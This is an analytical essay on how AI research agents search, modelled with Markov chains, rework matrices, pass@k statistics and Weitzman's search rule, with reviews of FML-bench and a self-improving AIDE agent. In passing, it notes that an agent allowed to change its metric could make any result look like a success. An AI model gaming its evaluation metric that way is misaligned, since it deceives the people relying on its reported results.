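The machine learning search tree largely merges the hypothesis space and the experiment space. Each node contains one hypothesis, one experiment and one score, so a low score may come from a bad idea or bad code. Some newer agents read the logs of past nodes to tell which. The range of experiments is also narrow, because an agent usually trains a model and measures m, and seldom runs an experiment just to find out how something works. The AI Scientist's successor does some exploratory work, running ablations to find out which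 parts matter and repeating experiments to see how much the results vary.

### What the description leaves out

The search begins after someone has chosen the task and the metric. An agent can then revise its hypothesis any number of times, but in real projects the task itself sometimes changes, as it did in Trehan and Chopra's jailbreak project when the detector failed. A search tree could store the experiments from before and after such a change, but the original metric could no longer rank them.

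Similarly, the description of research as search leaves out inventing a metric, because a search policy needs a score from the start. Researchers in a new area may have to decide what to measure before they can tell whether anything has improved. Benchmark designers have a good reason to fix the metric, since an agent that could change it might make any result look like a success.

The search framing also leaves out the decision that a problem isn't worth solving. The stopping rules that Toledo and colleagues list end a search when the budget runs out, progress stalls or the score reaches a target. None of them depends on whether the researcher's time would be better spent elsewhere. A search for the highest score also doesn't distinguish a useful failure from any other low score. The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on methods that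 hadn't worked.

The description can be extended to include a search over research questions, with a tree of experiments below each question. The original AI Scientist did a simple form of this, keeping a growing collection of ideas and rating each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. But those ratings were a language model's opinions of its own ideas, formed before any experiment had run. An experiment on a Kaggle task gets a measured score within hours, while the value of a research question may stay unclear until long after the project ends.

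## What repeated use of each skill does to the arithmetic

A search tree records what has happened in a project. Before a project starts, an evaluator can predict how long it will take from a simpler description that includes only the stages, such as hypothesis and implementation, and the chance of moving from each stage to each of the others. Those chances determine how often the project will use each skill, and therefore how much improving a skill would help.

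### Retrying a single step

The smallest change to the serial model is to let the researcher retry a step that fails. If each try at an implementation works with probability p, the researcher needs 1/p tries on average. In the serial model, a score of 0.8 means one project in five ends at this step. With retries, every project gets past the step, but it takes 1.25 tries on average, which makes the step 25% longer.

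*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a system in which a language model writes a program and other software tries to prove the program correct. The system goes through four stages in a fixed order and retries each one until it works. If each try succeeds with probability δ, the system needs 4/δ tries on average. At δ = 0.8, that is five tries, and the system always succeeds in the end, whereas the serial model gives it a 41% chance of success (0.8 to the fourth power).

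Dantas and colleagues ran more than 90,000 simulated trials, and all of them reached the end in about the predicted number of tries. The simulations assumed a constant δ, as the formula does, so they check the algebra, not how language models behave. The system also can repeat a stage but never goes back to an earlier one.

### Adding returns

A loop model needs both. Suppose a project has three stages, with these invented chances of moving between them:

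| From | To hypothesis | To implementation | To experiment | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Implementation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Experiment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

Every hypothesis leads to an implementation, which works 80% of the time. When it doesn't, the researcher tries again. After a valid experiment, 20% of projects finish, 50% return to the hypothesis because the result counts against it, and 30% return to the implementation because the idea still looks good but the code needs changing.

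This is an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the chance of each move depends only on the current state. The chain is absorbing if, from any state, the process can eventually reach a state it never leaves, which here is "finished".

This chain is small enough to work out the average number of visits by hand. Each experiment has a one-in-five chance of finishing the project, so the average project runs 5 experiments. Half of them lead back to the hypothesis, so with the original visit there are 3.5 visits to the hypothesis. The project arrives at implementation 3.5 times from a hypothesis and 1.5 times from an experiment. Each of these 5 arrivals takes 1.25 tries, which makes 6.25 visits to implementation.

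With more stages, it is easier to use a matrix. Let Q be the table without its last column. Each entry of Q is the chance of going from one stage to another in one step, and each entry of Q² is the chance of doing so in exactly two steps. Adding up all the possible numbers of steps gives the expected visits:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + ... = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit the project starts with. For the example, N is

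| Starting at | Hypothesis visits | Implementation visits | Experiment visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 3.5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Implementation | 2.5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Experiment | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

If each visit to the hypothesis stage takes one day, each visit to implementation two and each visit to experiment three, the average project takes 3.5 + 12.5 + 15 = 31 days. A plan that counted each stage once would allow six days, but only 16% of projects would finish that fast.

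The lower rows show how much work remains partway through. A project about to run its first experiment still has an average of 27.5 days left. If it has to return to the hypothesis after the experiment, the average goes back up to 31 days, the same as for a new project.

### Faster work or fewer rounds

Suppose a new tool makes coding ten times faster, so that each visit to implementation takes 0.2 days. The number of visits stays the same, and the average project shortens from 31 days to 19.75. If coding were instant, the other work would still take 18.5 days.

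Suppose instead that the chance of finishing after an experiment doubles to 40%, and the chances of the two kinds of return fall in proportion, to 37.5% and 22.5%. The average project then takes about 15.7 days. This change saves more because finishing earlier avoids further hypotheses, coding and experiments, which reduces the visits to every stage.

| Change | Hypothesis visits | Implementation visits | Experiment visits | Days |
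|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 6.25 | 5 | 31 |
| Code always works first time | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 28.5 |
| Coding ten times faster | 3.5 | 6.25 | 5 | 19.75 |
| Finishing rate doubled | 1.94 | 3.13 | 2.5 | 15.7 |

Raising the finishing rate from 20% to about 32% would save as much time as the tenfold gain in coding speed, but the arithmetic doesn't show which is easier to achieve. Better hypotheses, better experimental design or a better reading of the results could each raise the finishing rate, so it isn't a single component skill. Timing someone writing code is much easier than testing in isolation how often their experiments settle the question.

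The ranking also depends on how long each stage takes. If coding took six days a visit instead of two, the original project would last 56 days. Coding ten times faster would cut that to about 22 days, while doubling the finishing rate would cut it to about 28. The two improvements save the same amount of time when coding takes about 3.6 days a visit. Coding takes 40% of the project in the original example, but Owen's interviewees spend most of their time on engineering and debugging. For them, faster coding might well be the better improvement.

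A reliability score has a smaller effect than either. Raising the implementation score from 0.8 to 1 increases the chance of success by a quarter in the serial model, while here it shortens the project by 8%.

### Rework in engineering design

Engineers who study product development have used similar arithmetic for decades. In *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, Smith and Eppinger (1995) describe the same choice between faster iterations and fewer iterations. They also point out that standard project-planning charts can't handle circular dependencies between tasks.

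Their model, the work transformation matrix, treats the tasks as running in parallel. In each round, engineers work on every task, and the results create rework for the others. One of their examples is the design of a camera. Each entry below is the share of the task on the left that designers must redo after completely redoing the task at the top:

| Task to redo | Shutter | Viewfinder | Body | Film mechanism | Total work |
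|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Viewfinder | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Film mechanism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 |

In the first round, the designers do each task once in full. In the second, they redo 60% of the shutter, 90% of the viewfinder, 90% of the body and 40% of the film mechanism. If A is the matrix without the last column and u lists the work on each task in one round, then the next round's work is Au. The total over all rounds is (I − A)⁻¹ times the work in the first round. The last column shows these totals; for example, the designers do 3.8 times the original work on the viewfinder. The Markov chain calculation uses the same inverse because it also adds up an endless series of rounds.

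The largest eigenvalue of A determines whether the rework dies out. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a particular mix of tasks. In the camera example the largest is 0.674, so after the first few rounds, each round contains about 67% as much work as the one before. If it were above 1, each round would eventually create more work than it cleared and the design would never settle. Smith and Eppinger suggest this happens when no design can meet the specification, or when the designers refuse to compromise. They say it may then be right to abandon the project or change the specification.

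The process can converge even if one task creates a lot of rework. The entries under the film mechanism add up to 1, so redoing it creates a whole task's worth of rework elsewhere. The process still converges because the other tasks create less.

The matrix Q in the research example has a largest eigenvalue of about 0.93, so late in a project, the chance that it is still unfinished falls by about 7% per step, where a step is one visit to any stage. If the finishing rate doubles, that chance falls by about 16% per step. The largest eigenvalue of Q can't exceed 1 because its entries are the chances of moving between stages, so each row adds up to at most 1. The chain therefore can't represent a project in which repairing one part of the code breaks two others, but the work transformation matrix can, because it allows one task to create rework for several others at once.

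Smith and Eppinger tried their method on brake design at General Motors. The design had more than 100 parameters, and 28 of them depended on each other in loops. The engineers described how strongly each parameter depended on the others, and Smith and Eppinger converted these descriptions into values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. The car's rate of deceleration was reworked the most, with about 7.2 times its original work.

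Most of the rework came from two groups of parameters, one for stopping distance and one for heat. Stopping distance needed more rounds, but the engineers already had a simulation that made each round quick. They had no good simulation for heat and had to rely on slow physical tests, so the company started research on better heat models. Judged by the number of rounds alone, stopping distance would have looked like the bigger problem.

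The brake study had no data on how long each task took, so it couldn't test a predicted completion date. The method also assumes that the tasks and the links between them are known and don't change. Smith and Eppinger consider this reasonable for a mature product like brakes, but less so for a new technology, and machine learning research is more like a new technology. Their companion paper, *A Predictive Model of Sequential Iteration in Engineering Design* (1997), is the closest precedent for the three-stage example here. It models tasks that follow one another, take a fixed time and repeat at random.

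### Success within a budget

So far, the example project has continued until it succeeds. Real projects have a budget. Count one attempt as an implementation plus the experiment that follows if the code works. An attempt finishes the project with probability

q = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

which is what the serial model gives for the whole project. Any other outcome leads to another implementation, either directly or through a new hypothesis. If the budget allows n attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the project succeeds with probability

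P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Perfect implementation would raise q to 0.2. The two cases compare as follows:

| Attempts | Implementation works 80% of the time | Implementation always works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 40.7% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 96.9% | 98.8% |

Perfect implementation makes success 25% more likely with one attempt but only 8% more likely with ten, so the same gain in skill matters proportionally less when the researcher can retry. In absolute terms, the increase in the chance of success grows from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 9 with five, then shrinks to about 2 with twenty.

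It may be more useful to express the improvement in attempts. The researcher needs ten attempts at q = 0.16 to have at least an 80% chance of success, and eight at q = 0.2. Two extra attempts matter very little if each is a short training run, but a great deal if each occupies a large computing cluster for a month.

The average project in the example takes 6.25 attempts, but half of all projects finish within four. A minority of long projects pulls the average up. A team that plans for the average number of attempts still has about a one-in-three chance of needing more.

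### When some tasks are much harder than others

The formula assumes that every project has the same q. Suppose instead that half of all projects have a 32% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 16%, but ten attempts now solve only about 49% of the projects instead of 82.5%, because retrying never solves the impossible half.

In benchmarks, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, proves that when tasks differ in difficulty and k is at least two, pass@k is always lower than it would be if every task had the average success rate.

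The shortfall can be large. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the language model Qwen3.8-Max made three attempts at each of about 3,000 tasks that involve scientific software. The counts imply a success rate of about 16% per attempt, coincidentally the same as in the example. At that rate, the formula predicts that the model would solve about 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but it solved 27.9%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the model would have solved about 12 of them on all three attempts, but it solved 129.

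Stronger models show the same pattern. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that required fixing software security weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks, sometimes on 44 and never on the other 68. Its success rate per attempt was therefore at least 59.6%. At that rate, the formula predicts that four attempts would solve at least 97% of the tasks, but they solved 72.8%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate on single attempts was 6.6 points lower, but it solved slightly more tasks in four attempts, 73.6%, because it succeeded on some but not all attempts at 92 tasks. An evaluator who compares two agents on single attempts may therefore rank them wrongly for work that allows several attempts.

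Older results on machine learning tasks suggest that sorting tasks by difficulty solves only part of the problem. *AIDE* (2025) reports that the agent of that name, using OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of Kaggle competitions in one attempt and in nearly twice as many after six. The formula predicts 67% after six attempts. *MLE-bench* (2024), the source of those results, gives single-attempt rates of 34.3% for the easiest competitions, 8.8% for the middle group and 10.0% for the hardest. Applying the formula to each group and combining the results still gives nearly 60%, so competitions within a group must also differ a lot.

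It is better to estimate pass@k for each task and then take the average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate for a task with C successes in N attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − C failures) / (ways to choose k of the N attempts)

With 2 successes in 10 attempts, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. According to the paper, pass@k describes an agent's current performance and doesn't predict or limit what the agent could do after further training.

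These benchmarks restart each attempt from scratch, whereas attempts in a research project build on earlier ones. The benchmarks show how much tasks differ, but they don't test this loop. Extra time within a run can help. In the *ScienceFlow* tests on all 75 MLE-bench competitions, at least one of three runs had won a medal in 35 competitions after four hours, and in 54 by the end.

### Chances that change during a project

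A success rate for implementation measured on one task may not carry over to another, even within one kind of work. In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, Fang and Wang (2026) measured how often a language model's attempts to refine an earlier answer failed to produce a valid result. The failure rate was under 1% for working out the structure of molecules, 57% for programming problems and 82% for improving the prompts of a system that checks factual claims. Models and scoring methods differed between the tasks, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole range. By the 1/p rule, one valid result takes about one try at the lowest failure rate and between five and six at the highest.

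A skill's chance of success can also change during a single project. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents to reproduce known ways to train a small language model faster. In runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, crashing programs gradually came to outnumber working ones. A chain that fixes each skill's chance of success at 0.8 can't describe an agent whose code gets less reliable as it grows, or a researcher who learns from experience.

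The chain also has no memory, so the chance of success on the tenth visit to implementation is the same as on the first, whatever went wrong in between. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) found that real agents waste computing time by fixing the same bugs over and over. They ran AIDE with GPT-5-mini on nine prediction tasks, ten times each, for two hours a run. When a program crashed, AIDE passed the error only to the node created to debug it. The same mistake then recurred in other branches, sometimes dozens of times in one run.

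Au and colleagues added a shared list of known errors and fixes that every branch could see. Repeated bugs fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the share of programs that ran without an error rose from 54.7% to 79.0%. Of 90 runs, 38 earned a gold medal, up from 22. The shared list may not account for all of this improvement, because the new version also abandoned branches whose programs timed out.

If we treat those two shares as the chance that an implementation works, the example project would take about 37 days without the list and 31 with it. The model gives roughly the right saving once both chances have been measured, but it couldn't have predicted the change because it doesn't include information shared between branches. An evaluator could add separate stages, such as "implementation after a known bug", but would need many more records to estimate the extra chances.

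*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a way to check whether a chain fits. The method sorts the recorded steps of an agent's work into states, such as planning or retrying, and counts the moves between them. One test compares predicted and actual times to success. Another checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one helps predict the next move.

The paper applied both tests to 15 simulated sets of records in which the previous state mattered. The test of completion times rejected the simple chain in none of them, and the test of memory rejected it in all 15. A loop model can therefore predict how long projects take and still be wrong about how they move between stages. That would make it unreliable for comparing improvements, since the value of better coding depends on how often the project returns to coding. The fitted chains also passed tests on new records, but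 those came from controlled simulations, and the paper leaves raw records from real agent benchmarks for later work.

The example also assumes that a project can always continue. Suppose instead that after a valid experiment 20% of projects finish, 10% end because the team gives up, and the rest go back. Two thirds of projects then succeed eventually, because a valid experiment is twice as likely to finish a project as to end it in failure. The implementation score doesn't affect that figure as long as the team keeps retrying failed code. Better coding shortens the project, but it improves the chance of success only if there is a deadline or some other limit on attempts.

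## Choosing which directions to pursue and when to drop them

A researcher who can run several experiments and keep only the best result shouldn't choose directions by their average result. A direction with erratic results can be the better choice even if most of its experiments turn out badly, because a failure loses only the time spent on it and one large success is enough.

### Why variance helps

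Suppose a researcher has to choose between two directions. Results in the safe direction follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds fall between 0.5 and 1.5. Results in the risky direction have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If the researcher has time for only one experiment, the safe direction is better by one point on average.

If the researcher runs n independent experiments in one direction and keeps the best, the expected result is

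expected best = mean + standard deviation × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred.

| Experiments | Expected best, safe direction | Expected best, risky direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
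| 100 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The risky direction is ahead from the third experiment onwards, although about 69% of its results are worse than the safe direction's mean. A test that measures the average quality of a researcher's ideas would therefore rank the researcher with safe ideas higher, whatever the budget. To predict the outcome of a project with many tries, an evaluator also needs to know how much the ideas vary and how many the budget covers.

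The risky direction's advantage depends on the experiments being independent. If two thirds of the variance in its results comes from something all ten experiments share, such as one mistaken assumption, the expected best drops from 3.1 to about 1.8, no better than the safe direction. A language model that proposes ten versions of the same idea gains little from ten tries. The researcher also has to recognise the best result, and when scores are noisy, an experiment can score highest by luck.

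### Which direction to try first

Experiments usually take resources, and a researcher can look at one result before deciding whether to run the next. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a cost c to open and an unknown reward X. The searcher knows each box's possible rewards and their probabilities, opens the boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found.

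Leaving aside delays and interest, each box has a reservation value z, which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average gain from opening the box for a searcher who already has a reward of z, so at that reward the average gain equals the cost of opening it. Weitzman proved that the best plan is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

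Take two research directions that cost 1 each. The risky one has a 20% chance of yielding 10, the safe one has a 50% chance of yielding 6, and both otherwise yield nothing. Their reservation values are:

- risky: 1 = 0.2 × (10 − z), so z = 5
- safe: 1 = 0.5 × (6 − z), so z = 4

On its own, the safe direction earns 2 on average after costs and the risky one earns 1. The risky direction should still go first, as the value of each plan shows:

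- risky first: −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1 + 0.5 × 6) = 2.6
- safe first: −1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.2 × 10) = 2.5

A researcher who starts with the safe direction gets 6 half the time. When that happens, the risky direction is no longer worth the effort, because a 20% chance of gaining 4 more adds only 0.8 on average. The researcher therefore stops without finding out whether the risky direction would have yielded 10. If the researcher starts with the risky direction and it fails, the safe one is still worth trying.

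The order makes a difference of only 0.1 here. Having a second direction at all matters more, since the safe direction alone earns 2.

Weitzman's own example involves two technologies for making the same product. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) reworks it with no interest rate. The first technology costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal chances. The second costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. The first is cheaper, better on average and less variable, yet its reservation value is 70 and the second's is 140. Starting with the second is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with the first.

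Results below the reservation value don't affect the order. If a failed attempt in the safe direction still yielded 2, the safe direction's average reward would rise from 3 to 4, but its reservation value would stay at 4, so the risky direction would still go first. Weitzman explains that the only reason to open a box now rather than later is the chance of a reward high enough to end the search.

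The same values show when to drop a direction. A researcher who already has a result worth 4.5 should drop the safe direction but still try the risky one. Money already spent doesn't affect the decision.

### Where research departs from the rule

Weitzman himself listed many of the model's unrealistic assumptions and wrote that the rule "does not readily generalize". One such assumption is that the searcher has no deadline. If the budget in the example covers only one experiment, the researcher should choose the safe direction, which earns 2 on average instead of 1.

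To use the rule, a researcher also has to know the odds of success. The risky direction's reservation value is 10 − 1/p, where p is its chance of success, so it falls below 4 once p is less than one in six. Few researchers could tell a 20% chance from a 16% chance for an idea that nobody has tried, but that difference changes which direction comes first.

Researchers also rarely have to commit a fixed amount of time and money all at once. They can run a small pilot and stop if it goes badly. Beyhaghi and Cai describe an extension of the model in which each box opens in stages. The searcher recalculates the box's reservation value after each stage and always continues with the box whose reservation value is highest.

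Suppose the risky direction starts with a pilot that costs 0.2 and looks promising 40% of the time. A full experiment then costs 0.8 and has a 50% chance of yielding 10. If the pilot looks bad, the full experiment always fails. The total cost and the overall chance of success are the same as before, but the reservation value now solves

0.2 = 0.4 × (0.5 × (10 − z) − 0.8)

This gives z = 7.4 instead of 5, because the researcher skips the full experiment whenever the pilot looks bad. With the safe direction as a fallback, the plan is worth about 3.1 instead of 2.6. The option to quit early therefore makes risky directions more attractive. The calculation assumes that a bad pilot result means the idea is bad, but the code may be at fault instead.

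Follow-up experiments add another complication, because a researcher can't improve a program before writing it. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, a version of the rule still works when every box has one parent that the searcher must open first, as in a search tree. But the calculation requires knowing the whole tree and its odds in advance, and a researcher usually invents the next experiment after seeing the last result. When opening any one of several boxes can make another available, it is computationally hard even to find a plan guaranteed to earn a fixed fraction of the best possible value.

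Research directions also tend to share assumptions, so a result in one changes the odds in another. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search. But Beyhaghi and Cai report that when the connections between boxes are arbitrary, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would earn.

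Some of the model's assumptions do fit AI research agents. An agent that saves every version of its code can go back to its best result, as the model assumes, and most benchmarks count only that result. Agents can run experiments in parallel, which the model doesn't allow, but doing so may lose little value. In the two-direction example, running both directions at once is worth 2.4, only 0.2 less than the best sequence, and takes half as long as trying both in turn.

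### Greedy and broad search on the same tasks

A research agent doesn't know in advance how likely each direction is to work, so its developers have to choose a search policy and test it. The May 2026 version of *FML-bench* compares six agents on 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones). In each task, the agent tries to improve an established method from a public research codebase. A validation run takes at most 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

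Each agent had 100 steps per task and attempted every task in three rounds. Each use of the validation command counted as one step. All 324 runs used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, but the agents kept their own search policies, prompts and ways of remembering past results. At the end of each run, the benchmark's software tested the version with the best validation score once on hidden data.

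The score is the improvement over the starting method divided by the range between the worst and best possible results. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% scores 0.10, and anything worse than the starting method scores 0. The last column below shows the score if only the best test result from the three rounds counts.

| Agent | Search policy | Average of three rounds | Best of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
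| The AI Scientist's successor | best-first tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 0.245 |
| Autoresearch | greedy search | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| AIDE | greedy search with repairs to failed programs | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| OpenEvolve | evolutionary search | 0.151 | 0.190 |
| The AI Scientist, original version | separate lines of experiments | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.180 |

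The greedy search in Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch did practically as well as the four-stage tree search. Autoresearch is a different system from EvoMap's, which has almost the same name.

The original AI Scientist was much weaker. Its separate lines of experiments don't share results. On average, it reached its best validation score at step 49, compared with step 91 for Autoresearch. Many separate tries are useful, but an agent that builds on its successes can keep improving for longer.

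The original AI Scientist scored lower than its successor, and two tasks account for about 70% of the gap. It scored 0.008 on a privacy task, where the successor scored 0.482, and 0.048 on a continual learning task, where the successor scored 0.349. The agents also had different prompts and memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running ideas separately.

The two leaders differ by only 0.001, which is far too small to matter, since the variation on individual tasks implies a standard error of roughly 0.01 for each leader's overall average. Results varied widely between rounds. On the continual learning task, for example, the successor averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339. The original AI Scientist trailed the leaders by about 0.06, which is more than this kind of noise alone can explain.

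Three tasks have no worst possible score, so the benchmark measures them on a different scale. One of them, making a language model forget certain facts, has scores of up to 0.97 and raises every agent's average. Without those three tasks, the tree-search agent averages 0.161 and Autoresearch 0.162, so the near-tie doesn't depend on them.

Keeping the best of three rounds raises both leaders' scores by about a quarter, more than switching between their search policies would. But it uses three times the budget and chooses the best round using hidden test data, which a real researcher couldn't do.

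### How easily improvements can be found

*FML-bench* suggests that the best search strategy depends on how common improvements are. If many small changes help, greedy search can collect them one after another. If most changes fail, a greedy agent may get stuck because it discards any change that doesn't help immediately. An agent that keeps several branches open has more chances to find an improvement.

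To test this, they divided the tasks into two groups of nine, which they called dense and sparse. Autoresearch scored 0.349 on the dense tasks, more than any other agent. On the sparse tasks it scored 0.035, while the tree-search agent scored 0.067.

This supports the explanation less than it seems to. The measure used to split the tasks considers only steps that beat the starting method, and compares the size of their gains with how far the code had changed. A task can therefore count as dense even if successful changes are rare, as long as they bring large gains. The developers also calculated the measure from the results of the agents they were comparing. Two of the nine sparse tasks account for nearly all of the tree-search agent's lead over Autoresearch. On one of them, which tests whether a model is misled by the colour of handwritten digits, the tree-search agent's score varied a great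 deal between rounds.

The developers also built an agent, AdaptiveSearch, that starts with greedy search and switches permanently to a broader search if its normalised score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps. It then starts up to three branches from its best earlier versions and works on them in turn. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism, so changing a few settings isn't enough.

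AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 over the 18 tasks. It scored 0.345 on the dense tasks, nearly matching Autoresearch, and 0.071 on the sparse ones, which was the highest score. But its overall lead of 0.015 over the tree-search agent is about the size of the noise in the comparison.

The test also gave AdaptiveSearch an advantage. After the switch, it decides whether to try deeper changes by comparing how far its code has moved from the starting code with the furthest that any agent had moved on the same task in the earlier runs. An agent facing a new problem wouldn't know that maximum. The developers also tested it on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea. Switching when progress stalls may well be a good policy, but it needs a test on new tasks.

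### Which behaviours went with success

For each run, *FML-bench* also records twelve measures of the agent's behaviour. Some describe how the code changed. For these, software converts each version of the code into a list of numbers, with similar lists for programs that work in similar ways. The developers compared the measures with the final scores using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no consistent relationship.

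| Behaviour | Correlation with final score |
|---|---|
| High average progress over the run | +0.78 |
| Late first improvement | −0.29 |
| Changes spread over many directions | −0.14 |
| Large maximum distance from the starting code | +0.12 |
| Large average spread of versions | +0.09 |
| Many distinct kinds of solution | +0.01 |
| Many tokens (pieces of text) processed | −0.01 |
| Long running time | −0.09 |

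Only the first four are statistically significant. The first is partly true by definition, because a run with high average progress usually also ends well. The third and fourth are weak, and with twelve measures, one or two could pass the usual test by chance. Neither is significant within the dense tasks alone or the sparse tasks alone, so differences between the two kinds of task may explain part of the overall pattern.

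The timing of improvements matters more for deciding when to drop a direction. On the dense tasks, runs that improved early tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.44 between the step of the first improvement and the final score. That correlation disappeared on the sparse tasks (+0.02), where better runs tended to make a larger share of their progress in the second half (+0.24). An agent that abandons directions that start slowly may therefore do well on easy tasks but give up too soon on hard ones. However, these figures compare whole runs, and a run can contain several directions.

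### An earlier result that favoured diversity

The first version of *FML-bench*, released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, had eight tasks and reached a different conclusion, that exploring broadly was more productive than concentrating on a single direction. The revised version compared the original AI Scientist, a commercial version of AIDE, and Claude Code, a general coding agent prompted to refine one line of work. The AI Scientist came first on four of the eight tasks when it used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

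They also measured diversity, defined as the average distance between each version of the code and the centre of all the versions. They reported that greater diversity went with better results on five tasks, with correlations of 0.84 for continual learning and 0.63 for learning from few examples. For some of the other tasks they used a loose standard, counting p-values of up to 0.15 as suggestive evidence.

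That comparison had much weaker controls. Claude Code completed 7% of its assigned steps, often because the model ended the run itself. AIDE completed 54% or 69%, depending on its language model, and faults in the cloud service it ran on caused some of the shortfall. The AI Scientist completed all of its steps. Claude Code also used a different language model from the other two agents. Its short runs may explain both its low diversity and its weak results.

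The developers used the test data to choose the best of three rounds, which favours agents with variable results. This probably doesn't explain why the original AI Scientist did so well, because it came last on the best-of-three measure in May.

The May version kept the same measure of diversity but called it "exploration spread". Its correlation with the final score was +0.09, as shown in the table, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. The original AI Scientist and Autoresearch had similar spreads (23.7 and 23.4), but their average scores were 0.132 and 0.192. The May result deserves more weight because every agent had the same model, editor and number of steps.

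Neither version contradicts the argument that variance helps, because that argument is about variation in results and these measures capture variation in code. Ten very different programs can all score close to the starting method, and a small change to one program can bring a large gain.

### Dividing a budget among strategies

An agent can also learn during a run which kinds of direction are working. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this because of automated changes to its own code. The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE.

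The experiment began with AIDE-0, a simplified, greedy version of AIDE. A second agent proposed changes to AIDE-0's code and tested each new version on a set of research tasks. The agent kept a version only if that version scored higher on hidden data than the best so far. Over eight days it made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The last of these was AIDE-85, named after the step that produced it.

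AIDE-85 has five strategies for writing new solutions: conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble (a combination of several models), tuned specialist and robust simple. Each solution is labeled with the strategy that produced it, and its descendants inherit the label. At every step, the agent chooses a strategy and builds on the best solution with that label.

In 70% of steps, the search chooses a strategy with UCB1, a rule that gives extra weight to strategies it has rarely tried, much as Monte Carlo tree search does for branches. In the other 30%, it chooses at random, with higher odds for strategies that have produced a high best score. This second rule suits a search that keeps only its best result, because a strategy that has produced one excellent solution is still likely to be chosen even if many of its other solutions were poor.

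Every five steps, AIDE-85 also takes the best solution overall and tries to improve it with a different strategy. If the leading strategy has stalled, the agent can change approach without giving up its best code. Srikanth and colleagues show that in the first 60 solutions from one programming-contest task, nearly all of AIDE-0's descended from a single draft, while AIDE-85 kept several strategies going.

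They tested both versions, and an AIDE agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the changes.

| Benchmark | Type of task | AIDE-0 | AIDE-85 | Engineers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench lite | Kaggle competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| *FML-bench* | machine learning research | 0.150 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
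| WeatherBench 2 | weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

AIDE-85 did better than AIDE-0 on all four, but its lead over the engineers' version is within the noise on *FML-bench*. An earlier accepted version, AIDE-47, scored slightly higher than AIDE-85 on MLE-bench lite and WeatherBench 2, so the later changes didn't help everywhere.

The new search policy may not be the main reason for these gains. AIDE-0 includes its full history in every request for a new or improved solution, while AIDE-85 uses a short summary. By the end of a run, AIDE-85's prompts were typically about 7 times shorter on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on FML-bench. When the budget was set in money, shorter prompts also paid for more steps. AIDE-85 also has other safeguards, such as reminders about recurring errors, and Srikanth and colleagues write that it is unclear which components drive its performance.

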